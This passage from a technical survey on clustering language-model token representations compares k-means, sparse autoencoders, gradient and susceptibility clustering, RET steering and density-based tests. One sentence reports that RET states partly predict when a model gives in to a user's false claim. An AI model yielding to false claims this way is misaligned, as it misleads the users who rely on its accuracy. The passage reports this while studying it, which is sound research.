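| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| −2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 3 |

With k = 2, k-means groups 3 with 2 and −3 with −2, which gives J = 1. Grouping the inputs by output, 3 with −3 and 2 with −2, would give J = 26. The clusters therefore follow the sign of the input, which the layer discards.

This case matters less for most token clustering, which uses the residual stream, because the values of the separate neurons never reach that stream. Other unused results might reach it.

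### Colour and shape

The strongest objection to k-means concerns independent variables. Apollo Research describes a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn the four combinations, because this requires only one active feature per object instead of two.

In a k-means example, the horizontal axis is colour (blue = 1, red = −1), the vertical axis is shape (square = 1, circle = −1), and each kind of object has one vector.

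| k | Best clusters | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four objects together | 8 |
| 2 | Blue and red, or squares and circles | 4 |
| 3 | One pair that shares a colour or shape, and two single objects | 2 |
| 4 | The four combinations | 0 |

At k = 2, the two divisions are equally good and the algorithm returns one of them. No value of k returns both variables, although two directions would be enough to describe them.

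K-means needs 2ⁿ clusters to separate every combination of n independent binary variables, which is 1,024 clusters for 10 variables and 1,048,576 for 20. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that separate features matter for understanding networks because their number grows in proportion to n, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) divides about 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters, enough for every combination of only six binary variables. Even the 32,000 groups that Shafran and colleagues use are too few for 15 variables.

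These figures apply only if all combinations occur. In practice, many features are rare or exclude one another. If at most two of 20 features are present together, there are only 211 combinations (none, 20 single features and 190 pairs). Clustering can handle that many, though it still won't show that a pair consists of two features.

In the example, a researcher might recover colour and shape from the centroids' positions, because the step from red square to blue square is the same as the step from red circle to blue circle. But the model could instead give each combination its own direction, at right angles to the others. Olah notes that a simple classifier could still detect "red" in this second representation, even though the representation has no separate feature for red. K-means with k = 4 returns the same four clusters in both cases, so a researcher can't tell the two representations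 apart from a list of clusters and their members.

Combined features also occur in real models. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, and found that a feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains the two SAEs together and penalises the first for features that the second can easily rebuild from shared parts. This should make the features less composite, but the penalty depends only on the SAEs' own directions, so it can't establish whether later layers read "scientist" and "Germany" separately.

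### One label per token

A related objection comes from researchers who think of a representation as a sum of several features. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) studied older word vectors, which are the same in every context. It found that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. Its method describes each word with a few directions from a shared set of about 2,000. The paper notes that the method becomes ordinary clustering if it can use only one direction per word.

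In a transformer, the context often settles which sense a word has, but k-means must still give one label to a vector that encodes the word, the topic and the grammar. As in Rumbelow's example of colour and language, the clusters follow the strongest feature. Suppose changing the word moves the vector by 5 units, changing the topic moves it by 2 and changing the tense moves it by 1, with the three directions at right angles. Two uses of one word that differ in both topic and tense are then at a squared distance of 5, while two different words with the same topic and tense are at 25. With a limited number of clusters, k-means will mostly separate words, and the labels will leave out topic and tense. These features may still matter to the model, since a feature's size is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

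In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) give some idea of how much information a single label loses. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. They then replaced the output of every attention head and MLP with a sum of the most similar vectors from a fixed list, called codes, and trained the models further to work with these codes. The table shows how often the models then generated a valid next state.

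| Codes summed at each point | Valid next states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.65% |
| 4 | 76.32% |
| 16 | 91.53% |
| 128 | 95.82% |
| No codes (original model) | 96.77% |

The lists also differed in length, so the number of codes summed was not the only change. One code per attention head was enough for 96.39% when the MLPs were left unrestricted, so the objection is stronger for some parts of a model than for others.

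In the version with one code, swapping the MLP codes for those of another state shifted the predictions almost entirely to that state. These codes were the model's categories, but only because further training had forced the model to use them. Performance was significantly worse in early trials, where Tamkin and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed and fitted the codes only to reconstruct its activations, which is much closer to ordinary clustering.

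Shafran and colleagues describe each activation vector by a region's centre and a position within the region. They tested whether changing selected parts of this description changed Gemma-2-2B's answers as expected. How much accuracy was lost by using only the centres depended on the variable. For the continent of a place, the centres alone did as well as the full description, at about 86%. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced accuracy from 80% to 39%.

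### Replies to the argument

Some readers of Apollo Research's post replied that intervening on a feature can show whether the model uses it. One answer was that a direction close to the one the model uses would also pass this test. Another was that researchers who need information about the computation to find the right features have already accepted the post's main claim. The second answer is convincing against anyone who relies on activations alone, but less so against a researcher who treats clusters as guesses and then tests them.

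Another reader argued that a description can be useful even if the model divides things differently. Someone who finds "red square" and "red circle" clusters has learned that the model represents colour and shape, and can add the two clusters' effects to get the effect of red. The reply was that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which describe the activations without any error. The reader answered that neurons are much harder to interpret, which seems right for exploring a model. But for k-means, this advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows. With ten binary variables, a researcher would have to recognise that 512 of the 1,024 clusters together make up "red".

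The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may". They also accepted that SAEs do not always learn combinations. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, describing them by combination takes nine features and describing them separately takes six, so SAE training favours keeping them separate. K-means lacks this pressure because it always assigns one label.

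The post suggests, as one remedy, decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since done this for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original, and train the pieces so that any input needs only a few of them. The output must stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed, even one chosen to change it as much as possible. They understood the pieces well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The model is very small by current standards, and the method yields pieces of the weights, not groups of tokens.

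## The view that tokens should be grouped by their effect on the model

Later layers can treat similar vectors differently and different vectors alike, so some researchers cluster tokens by how the model processes them rather than by the vectors themselves. They describe each token by, for example, how its prediction depends on the model's weights, then group tokens with similar descriptions.

Two of these methods, gradient clustering and susceptibility clustering, also change the items being grouped to predictions, each consisting of a context and the token that follows it. In "f(", for example, the item consists of the context "f" and the bracket, which the model has to predict.

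### Gradient clustering

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a language model's knowledge comes in separate units, which they called quanta. A quantum is a module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or provides some other basic skill. They looked for quanta in a trained model by clustering gradients.

A model's loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. The gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same module, small changes to its weights should affect both losses in a similar way, and weights elsewhere should matter little to either. The method has three steps:

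1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token, using only the weights in the attention heads and MLPs, and divide it by its length.
2. Take the cosine c between each pair of gradients and convert it into a similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π, which runs from 0 to 1.
3. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as a network with links of these strengths, computes coordinates that place strongly linked tokens near each other, and runs k-means on the coordinates.

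K-means therefore still draws the final boundaries, and the researcher still chooses the number of clusters.

Some algebra shows how this differs from clustering the vectors. Suppose a weight matrix receives the vector x at a single position, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient for the matrix is the product of δ and x, so for two tokens

cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(x₁, x₂) × cos(δ₁, δ₂)

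The first factor compares the vectors, as ordinary clustering does, and the second compares how the rest of the model responds to them. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.9 but the later layers use them in unrelated ways, the second factor is near zero, so the gradients' similarity is too. In a full transformer the gradient also sums over positions, so the formula is only a guide.

Because the two factors multiply, the method groups tokens by how the model computes a result, not by the result. In the earlier absolute-value example, 3 and −3 give the same output through different neurons. The neurons' values, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are at right angles, so the gradients for the output weights are too. Gradient clustering would therefore put 3 and −3 in separate clusters, as k-means does.

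Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens, using a Pythia model with 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They used only tokens that the model predicted with a probability of about 90% or more, because a model that cannot predict a token may have no mechanism for doing so. They also removed many tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase, since these were common and clustered poorly.

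With 400 clusters, many but not all were coherent. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the number to predict varied. Most clusters, however, involved predicting a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained nouns that the story had already mentioned.

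Single-token clusters may be so common because of how δ is calculated. The calculation starts at the output, where δ depends heavily on which token was correct, and works backwards through the layers. Two predictions of the same token therefore begin with similar values of δ, whatever the context. The team left out the weights that turn vectors into token scores, partly to avoid this influence, but the correct token still affects the gradients of all the earlier weights.

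The team also tried the method on a network with known subtasks. Each input indicated one of 500 subtasks, and the network had to compute whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of ones. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different subtasks. But the subtask frequencies fell with rank as a power law with exponent 1.4, while the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about 1.1. Gradients therefore contain information about which computation the network performs, but the clusters can misrepresent how common each computation is, even when the subtasks are separate by design.

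Tokens in ordinary text are harder to group because predicting one may require several skills. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, not in one jump. If quanta exist, most tokens probably depend on more than one. Assigning each token to a single cluster is then a simplification, as it is for residual-stream vectors. The team called the assumption "likely unrealistic".

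### Susceptibilities

*Towards Spectroscopy*, from the research organisation Timaeus, measures the response of each part of the model separately. It asks how each part would adjust if one token in one context became slightly more common in the training text. Retraining the model for every token would be far too expensive, but a result from statistical physics gives the first-order answer from random variation around the trained weights. For a component C, a context x and a next token y, the susceptibility is

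χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w is a random setting of the weights near the trained one, and settings with lower loss are more likely. ℓ(w) is the loss on y after x, and L(w) is the average loss over all text. The observable φ(w) is the rise in average loss when only the weights of C differ from their trained values. The team sampled the settings by running a noisy form of training that moves around near the trained weights.

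In a simplified example, three samples of an attention head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss on one token exceeds the average loss by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in those samples. The average of the products is 0.053 and the product of the averages is 0.04, so the covariance is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. A second token whose loss always exceeds the average by 0.2 has a susceptibility of zero. Damage to this head therefore raises the loss on the first token by more than it raises the average loss, and raises the loss on the second by about as much as the average.

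Pythia-14M, the main model in the experiment, has 32 components in this analysis, so each token gets a vector of 32 numbers. The team computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile.

The paper also explains why the vectors should form groups. It breaks the text distribution down into modes, which are patterns linking kinds of context to kinds of continuation. Take three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and either may follow the third with equal probability. One mode covers what the three have in common. The other contrasts the two continuations, with weights of 1, −1 and 0 for the three contexts, so the ambiguous context plays no part in it. The susceptibility vector of a token is then a weighted sum over modes:

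χ = s₁χ₁ + s₂χ₂ + … − constant

Each s measures how strongly the token and its context express a mode, and depends only on the text. Each χ on the right is the model's response to that mode. If a model has learned nothing about the contrast between capitals and new lines, its response to that mode is close to zero, and tokens that differ only in this respect get the same vector, though their activations may still differ.

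The same formula also implies that two tokens expressing the same modes to the same degree have similar vectors, whatever the model's responses are. A cluster can therefore reflect a regularity in the text that the model responds to in some way, even if no part of the model specialises in it.

### The 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Before clustering, the team rescaled each component's values and subtracted the average over the components from each token's vector. The subtraction removes the response that all components share. The paper equates it with removing the first principal component, which accounts for 71% of the variance. The clusters are therefore based on the smaller part of the variation, where the components differ.

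The clustering algorithm links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. It then looks for sets with low conductance:

conductance = weight of links leaving the set / total weight of links at its members

If the links at all members add up to 100 and links worth 20 lead outside, the conductance is 0.2. (For sets larger than half the network, the formula divides by the total for the tokens outside.) The search repeats four steps:

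1. Choose a random token that the search has not yet dealt with.
2. Follow a random walk along the links that returns to this token with probability 0.001 at each step, and rank tokens by how often the walk reaches them.
3. Go down the ranking and find the cut-off that gives the lowest conductance.
4. Accept the tokens above the cut-off as a cluster, unless there are fewer than 20 of them or they make up more than 99% of the ranked tokens.

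The 99% rule discards the dense middle of the data, where no cut-off separates one set from the rest. Unlike k-means, the algorithm does not need the number of clusters in advance and can leave tokens unassigned. It found 510 clusters, averaging 976 tokens each, which together cover at most 64% of the sample.

The clusters separate different uses of the same token. An opening bracket after a function name falls in a different cluster from one that introduces an option in a multiple-choice question, and the dollar sign that starts a LaTeX formula is in a different cluster from the one that ends it. Other clusters group different tokens that have the same role, such as the variable names "h", "u" and "y" after a multiplication sign. In HTML, the clusters follow the order of the markup, with several for the opening angle bracket, others for the tag name and its attributes, and more for the closing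 tag.

Claude Opus 4.5 labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described over 90% of their examples. The researchers also looked for matching SAE features in the related model Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active at the predicted token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the cluster's examples. They found matches for 259 clusters (50.8%), and nearly all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other clusters. Agreement between such different methods makes it unlikely that these groups are artifacts of the clustering algorithm, but both methods could be detecting the same regularities in the text.

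The conductance of the same 510 clusters stayed well below 1 when measured using susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. This test is easy to pass, because many of the clusters contain only occurrences of the same token in similar contexts, and almost any model would respond more similarly to those than to a random set.

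In the most informative comparison, plain random noise around the trained weights replaced the sampling of low-loss weights. With this change, the algorithm found 288 clusters averaging 567 tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The original groups therefore depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, as the theory predicts. Both versions used the trained model, so the comparison does not show how many of the groups would appear before training.

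### A state that predicts itself

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* again starts from the activations but compresses them first. Its method, RET, learns a short summary of the model's state whose current value can be used to predict its next value. The idea comes from thermodynamics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough for many purposes without tracking individual molecules. Two tokens are close in RET if the processing around them is likely to continue in a similar way.

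A small network, the encoder, reads all the vectors from one middle layer up to the current token t and produces a state zₜ of 128 numbers. A second network, T, predicts the next state from this one alone. Training minimises the sum of absolute differences

‖T(zₜ) − z′ₜ₊₁‖₁

where z′ comes from a copy of the encoder that changes slowly. Without the slow copy, the encoder could reach a perfect score by producing the same numbers for every text. The language model itself stays fixed throughout.

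The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it solved mathematics problems. The team centred and normalised the model's states, ran k-means with k = 64, and merged the 64 centroids into 12 groups. GPT-5.4 used example passages to give the groups names such as problem setup, symbolic transformation, exploratory search and final solution. On one held-out problem, GPT-OSS-20B spent a long stretch in symbolic transformation while it expanded a polynomial. It moved to exploratory search when it wrote "Wait, we already added 6", then went back to the algebra.

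The team applied the same clustering to that layer's raw vectors, to vectors reduced with PCA and to SAE features. These clusters mostly followed individual words and switched often, at points with no obvious connection to the steps of the solution. The evidence for this is mainly a visual comparison of coloured texts.

One test compared RET with SAEs. A language model described the course of each solution from its text, and another described it from the sequence of RET groups or SAE features. A panel of models then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Over 100 solutions, the average rating was 5.74 for RET, 4.86 for an SAE trained so that its features change slowly from token to token, and 3.52 for an ordinary SAE.

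RET's clusters are stable partly because its encoder can combine all earlier vectors directly, while the raw clusters use one vector per token, and because its training rewards states that change predictably. Even so, in the five groups for which the paper gives figures, the model stayed in one cluster for an average of only 2.9 to 4.7 tokens, though neighbouring clusters in the same group can together form longer stretches.

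RET's main aim, however, was a representation whose next state could be predicted from its current one. On the mathematics problems, a predictor explained 91% of the variance in RET's next state, compared with 72% for the best alternative and 61% for the slow SAE. The team trained only RET specifically for predictability, but the slow SAE's result shows that changing slowly and being predictable are different properties.

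### Steering between clusters

The steering results are stronger evidence that RET's clusters relate to what the model does. During generation, the team adjusted the middle-layer vector to move the RET state towards the centre of a chosen cluster. Asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 11, GPT-OSS-20B normally added them one at a time. When the team steered it towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval", it used the formula n(n + 1)/2 instead. Steering it away from the cluster that was active during the addition had the same effect. GPT-5.4 had named that cluster "factor exponent bookkeeping", which is a poor description of adding numbers.

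For the sum from 1 to 61, the model used the formula every time, and no steering made it add the terms individually. The team concludes that steering can shift the model between approaches that are already plausible for a prompt, but can't create new ones.

The team also steered the model towards a cluster for resolving ambiguity on 33 prompts, including geometry and creative writing. The expected behaviour appeared on 30 prompts, compared with 20 when steering with SAE features, which the team had tuned more heavily. This test is much broader than the two patching examples for Qwen2.5, but it covers only one of the 64 clusters. Like those examples, it tests a cluster's centre and not its boundaries.

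RET's general-purpose states also missed some information relevant to particular behaviours. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, they predicted better than chance whether the model would give in to a user's false claim, but states trained with labels for this behaviour did better. The features that organise a mathematical solution may not determine how a model responds to pressure.

### Meaning and mechanism together

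Grouping by processing would add little to grouping by meaning if texts with similar meanings always came from similar processing. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, tested whether they do, using whole answers instead of tokens. They had Qwen3-8B generate 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions and represented each answer with two vectors.

The first vector comes from a separate model that represents the meaning of a text. The second describes the mechanism and is built with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature active in the question, the team multiplied its activation by the gradient of an answer token's score, then averaged over all tokens of the answer. The result estimates how much each feature contributed to that answer.

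Their clustering method minimises

H + β[γ × (spread in meaning) + (1 − γ) × (spread in mechanism)]

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises as answers are spread across more clusters. A larger β allows more clusters, and γ sets the relative weight of meaning and mechanism. The table shows the average spread within clusters for β = 1 and γ = 0.5, with k-means set to produce a similar entropy.

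| Clustering | Spread in meaning | Spread in mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| K-means on meaning | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| K-means on mechanism | 0.18 | 29.48 |
| Both together | 0.18 | 9.15 |

Answers with similar meanings had different mechanisms. When the same algorithm grouped answers by meaning instead of by mechanism, the spread in mechanism was 43% larger. Cho and colleagues also give examples of answers with different meanings that had similar mechanisms.

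The much lower figure for the joint method warrants more caution. The method grouped tokens more tightly by mechanism than k-means did on mechanism alone, even though it also had a second aim. At least part of this difference must come from the algorithm, because the table measures spread in mechanism by absolute distance, which the joint method minimises directly, while k-means minimises squared distance.

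When asked who sang "If God was one of us", the model named many different artists, most of them wrong. With β = 0.5, the joint method found three clusters, which differed in style. One contained solo artists with the song title in bold, another contained bands with a description of their members, and the third had plainer formatting. The mechanism vectors average over every token of the answer, including the formatting, so they may reflect how the model writes a sentence more than how it recalls a name.

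Cho and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflect causes by strengthening or weakening the 5 or 10 features that contributed most to a typical answer in each cluster. They measured how the scores of answers in that cluster changed. For the joint clusters, the correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was between 0.20 and 0.39, depending on the settings. Features from a randomly chosen answer in the same cluster gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.23, and features from clusters based on meaning alone gave about zero (−0.13 to 0.05). Clustering by meaning alone therefore did little to identify features that influence similar answers. Even the best correlations are modest, and Cho and colleagues note that other sets of features might work equally well.

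### Cost, scale and modules

Measuring a token's effect usually takes much more computation than recording its vector, so most of these experiments used small models or small samples.

| Method | Models | Sample | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering | Pythia with 19 million parameters, TinyStories-33M | 10,000 tokens per model | A few hours on one GPU for the Pythia similarities |
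| Susceptibilities | Pythia, 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 780,000 tokens | Up to five days on 16 to 40 GPUs per model |
| RET | GPT-OSS-20B for the clusters | About 3.9 million tokens to name them | 20 to 30 GPU-hours to record vectors, 1 to 2 hours to train |

Gradient clustering compares every pair of tokens, so 10,000 tokens require about 50 million comparisons between gradients that each have 19 million entries. Susceptibilities avoid such large comparisons by reducing each token to a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, but the sampling becomes harder as models grow. The algorithm found between 241 and 358 clusters in the larger Pythia models, fewer than in the smallest, although larger models should respond to more patterns. The paper suggests that noisier sampling, less reliable distances in higher dimensions and overlapping responses may all contribute to the lower count.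 RET scales best because it uses activations, but these measure the model's response to a token less directly.

None of these descriptions establishes a functional module. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while removing a head is a large change that other heads may compensate for. Susceptibilities cover a wider neighbourhood of the trained weights and have a separate value for each component, but similar values still don't show that two tokens depend on a shared module. Both may depend on the same mixture of general-purpose heads, each of which also affects predictions of many other tokens. Grouping tokens by which head's removal makes the model predict them worse comes closer to a test of modules, because it measures the effect of removal directly.

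## Do token representations form groups, or does k-means divide a continuum?

K-means returns k clusters for any data with at least k distinct points, so getting 64 or 2,048 clusters is not evidence that the vectors form groups. A group here means a dense region separated from other dense regions by a region with fewer vectors.

If points are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12. K-means cuts the interval into k equal pieces, each with a variance of 1/(12k²). The clustering therefore removes a share of 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which is 75% for two clusters and 93.75% for four, even though the points form no groups.

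A low share of explained variance isn't evidence against groups either. For example, two equal-sized groups could have centres 20 units apart along one direction, with a variance of 1 within each group in each of 1,000 directions. The groups would hardly overlap, yet assigning each token to its group would explain only about 9% of the total variance.

### Tests for the existence and number of groups

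Some of the standard checks for separate groups fail on the evenly spread interval. The table gives the results for the best division of the interval at each k, and the variance that k-means removes from a one-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve), which also has no separate groups.

| k | Variance removed, even spread | Average silhouette, even spread | Variance removed, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
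| 2 | 75% | 0.63 | 64% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 0.59 | 81% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 0.57 | 88% |

The silhouette score compares a vector's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and researchers often choose the k with the highest average. A rule of thumb treats an average above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure. The even spread exceeds 0.5 at every k in the table, and its average is highest at k = 2, so a researcher using this method would report two groups. The method can't select the correct answer, one group, because b is undefined when there is only one cluster.

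The gap statistic does allow that answer. It compares J, the total squared distance that k-means minimises, with its value on reference data spread evenly over a box around the real data:

gap(k) = average log J on the reference data − log J on the real data

The usual rule picks the smallest k whose gap is at least as large as the gap at k + 1 minus a margin for random error. On the interval, the data and the reference have the same distribution, so the rule normally returns one group. It can fail when the data lie on a curve. For points spread evenly around a circle, J falls roughly as 1/k², while for reference points spread evenly over the surrounding square, it falls roughly as 1/k. The gap therefore keeps growing as k rises, and the rule can return many groups where there are none.

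Another check is stability under resampling, or how well the clusterings of two random subsamples agree. Agreement can be measured with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement. Rumbelow's comparison of shuffled streams was one such test. But the even spread passes this test despite having no groups, because two clusters always meet near its middle. Real groups can also fail if k is wrong. With three equally spaced groups of equal size and k = 2, k-means may merge either neighbouring pair, depending on the sample.

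The last check uses a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. The researcher draws an equally large sample from it, runs the same pipeline on both datasets, and looks for tighter clusters in the real data. The Gaussian is a useful baseline because it preserves the cloud's long and short directions. However, in the table, k-means removes 75% of the variance from the evenly spread interval and 64% from its matching Gaussian, although neither has groups. Passing the test therefore rules out a single Gaussian cloud but not other continuous shapes.

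### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Testing whether clusters differ significantly is circular if the test uses the same vectors that defined the clusters. For example, k-means with two clusters splits 100 points spread evenly between 0 and 1 into halves with averages of 0.25 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.14 in each. An ordinary t-test comparing the halves gives a t-value of about 17, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant. The averages had to differ because k-means put the low numbers in one cluster and the high numbers in the other.

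Training a classifier to predict the cluster labels from the vectors has the same problem. Each k-means boundary is a flat surface halfway between two centroids, so a linear classifier can reproduce the clusters perfectly whether or not there are gaps between them.

Holding out half of the data does not help if the researcher assigns the held-out vectors to their nearest centroids and then compares positions across clusters, because position again determines the assignment. Held-out data are useful for testing something that played no part in the assignment, such as an independently labelled property of the text. Holding out whole documents is best, since tokens from the same passage resemble one another.

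Selective inference keeps the original data but corrects the significance test. It compares the observed difference between clusters only with differences in datasets that k-means would have divided in the same way. Versions for k-means generally assume that observations are independent and have Gaussian noise around their true values. Neither assumption suits token representations well, because neighbouring tokens share context and a model normally computes the same vector each time it processes the same text.

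Even a valid test of this kind only checks whether two clusters have the same true average. The two ends of a continuum also have different averages, so to find out whether the representations form groups, a researcher has to measure the density between the clusters.

### Density peaks in exam questions

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, did this for 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They took the vector at the last token of each prompt, at every layer of several Llama and Mistral models, and looked for peaks in three steps:

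1. Estimate how many dimensions the vectors locally occupy. In Llama-3-8B this number never rose above about 21, although the vectors have 4,096 entries.
2. Estimate the density at each vector from the size of the ball that contains its 16 nearest neighbours. A small ball means a high density.
3. Find the peaks, and merge two neighbouring peaks unless the density at the higher-density pass between them is lower than sampling error would explain.

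Unlike k-means, this procedure can return a single group. In the first half of Llama-3-8B, it found dozens, but the result depended heavily on whether the prompt included worked examples.

| Llama-3-8B, first half of the layers | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of density peaks | Below 40 | 60 to 70 |
| Share of vectors in the dense core of a peak | About 0.2 | About 0.6 |
| Best agreement with the 57 subjects (ARI) | About 0.25 | 0.82 |

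At the layer with the best agreement, more than 80% of the vectors in 75 of the 77 peaks came from a single subject. Beyond the middle of the model, the number of peaks fell to between 10 and 20.

This is good evidence that a layer can contain real groups. But only five examples are available for each subject, so the five-example prompts for a subject share most of their text. Some of the grouping may reflect that shared text rather than a general division of knowledge into subjects. The same models formed much weaker groups when the prompt contained only the question. The experiment also used one vector per prompt, so it doesn't show whether all the tokens of ordinary text form groups.

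The best evidence on this question comes from *Beyond Linear Concepts* by Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026). They sampled 100,000 token positions from Wikipedia text in nine models with up to 32 billion parameters. At each layer, they compressed the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and then clustered them with HDBSCAN, which can leave vectors unassigned.

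The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 44.7%, falling from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in later ones. A score for how well low-density regions separate the clusters, which runs from −1 to 1, had a median of 0.27 and also tended to be lower in later layers. These results suggest some dense groups with many tokens between them. UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the original vectors may be less clearly separated than these figures imply.

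The share is probably higher in early layers because all occurrences of a token start from the same vector, apart from any added information about position. The model therefore begins with one group for each token in the vocabulary, and attention then spreads the members of each group apart. Finding groups in an early layer may thus show little more than that the vocabulary is discrete.

Older results are similarly mixed. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai and colleagues, 2021) found both isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces in the representations of BERT and related models. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that an isotropic space, where vectors spread equally in all directions, cannot contain clusters. The two papers are compatible if the spread is even only within each cluster. However, an uneven spread does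 not show that there are clusters, because a single elongated cloud is also uneven.

### Groups that attention creates

Training may not be the only source of groups. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, proved that attention with fixed weights tends to draw the tokens of a text together. The same team developed the theory in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023). It treats each token as a point on a sphere and depth as time t. In the simplest version, which leaves out the MLPs and has no learned weights, token i moves according to

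dxᵢ/dt = P(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ)

where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ), the weights for each token add up to 1, and P keeps only the movement along the sphere. Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and a larger β gives nearby tokens more of the weight.

If three tokens lie on a circle at 0, 20 and 120 degrees and β = 4, the token at 0 degrees gives 56% of its weight to itself, 44% to the token at 20 degrees and only 0.1% to the token at 120 degrees. The two close tokens soon meet, while the third barely affects them. With many tokens, this quickly produces a few clusters, which then merge very slowly until only one point remains.

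The temporary clusters can last a long time. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) simulated 200 tokens that attend only to earlier ones. The tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these had hardly moved by time 500. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) proved that such long-lasting states arise in an idealised model with very many tokens that start evenly spread.

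Geshkovski and colleagues also examined a trained model, ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly. For one Wikipedia paragraph, more and more pairs of token representations had a cosine similarity near 1 as depth increased. This does not by itself show that the tokens form separate groups, because a large offset shared by all the representations would also bring the cosines close to 1, even if the representations formed a single cloud.

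The forum post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* (2026) tested the theory more widely, on ALBERT, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2, with prompts of about 23 to 512 tokens. It also tested untrained copies of two models, with random weights. In the untrained ALBERT, nearly all pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by about the third layer. The trained base version had almost no such pairs after the 12 layers it normally uses. In the untrained GPT-2 Large, the share of such pairs levelled off at about 75%, much higher than in the trained version.

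The architecture therefore draws tokens together without any training, and training mostly counteracts this. The trained models kept several persistent groups, while the untrained ALBERT formed many short-lived groups before its tokens collapsed into one. The simple theory also predicts that the interaction energy, which is higher when tokens are closer together, rises at every step. It did not in any trained model, so attraction alone cannot explain how their groups form.

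The post's cluster counts are less informative than its comparison with random weights, because it set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to two. Any close pair of tokens could count as a cluster, including two occurrences of the same word.

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) presents a newer theory that includes training. In it, a simplified MLP learns to reduce a loss at the output while attention keeps pulling tokens together. A penalty on large weights favors an MLP that does little until the last layers. The tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle, and can leave the cluster in the last layers, where their final positions affect the loss. The team confirmed this pattern in simulations with 64 tokens but did not test it in a trained language model.

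This theory concerns tokens within one text, but most researchers pool tokens from thousands of texts before clustering. If attention makes the tokens within each text more similar, the pooled vectors may partly group by document. A researcher could mistake such a group for a topic the model has learned to distinguish. Sampling only one or a few tokens from each document would reduce this risk, and running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much grouping the architecture produces by itself.

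### Reasoning sentences without sharp groups

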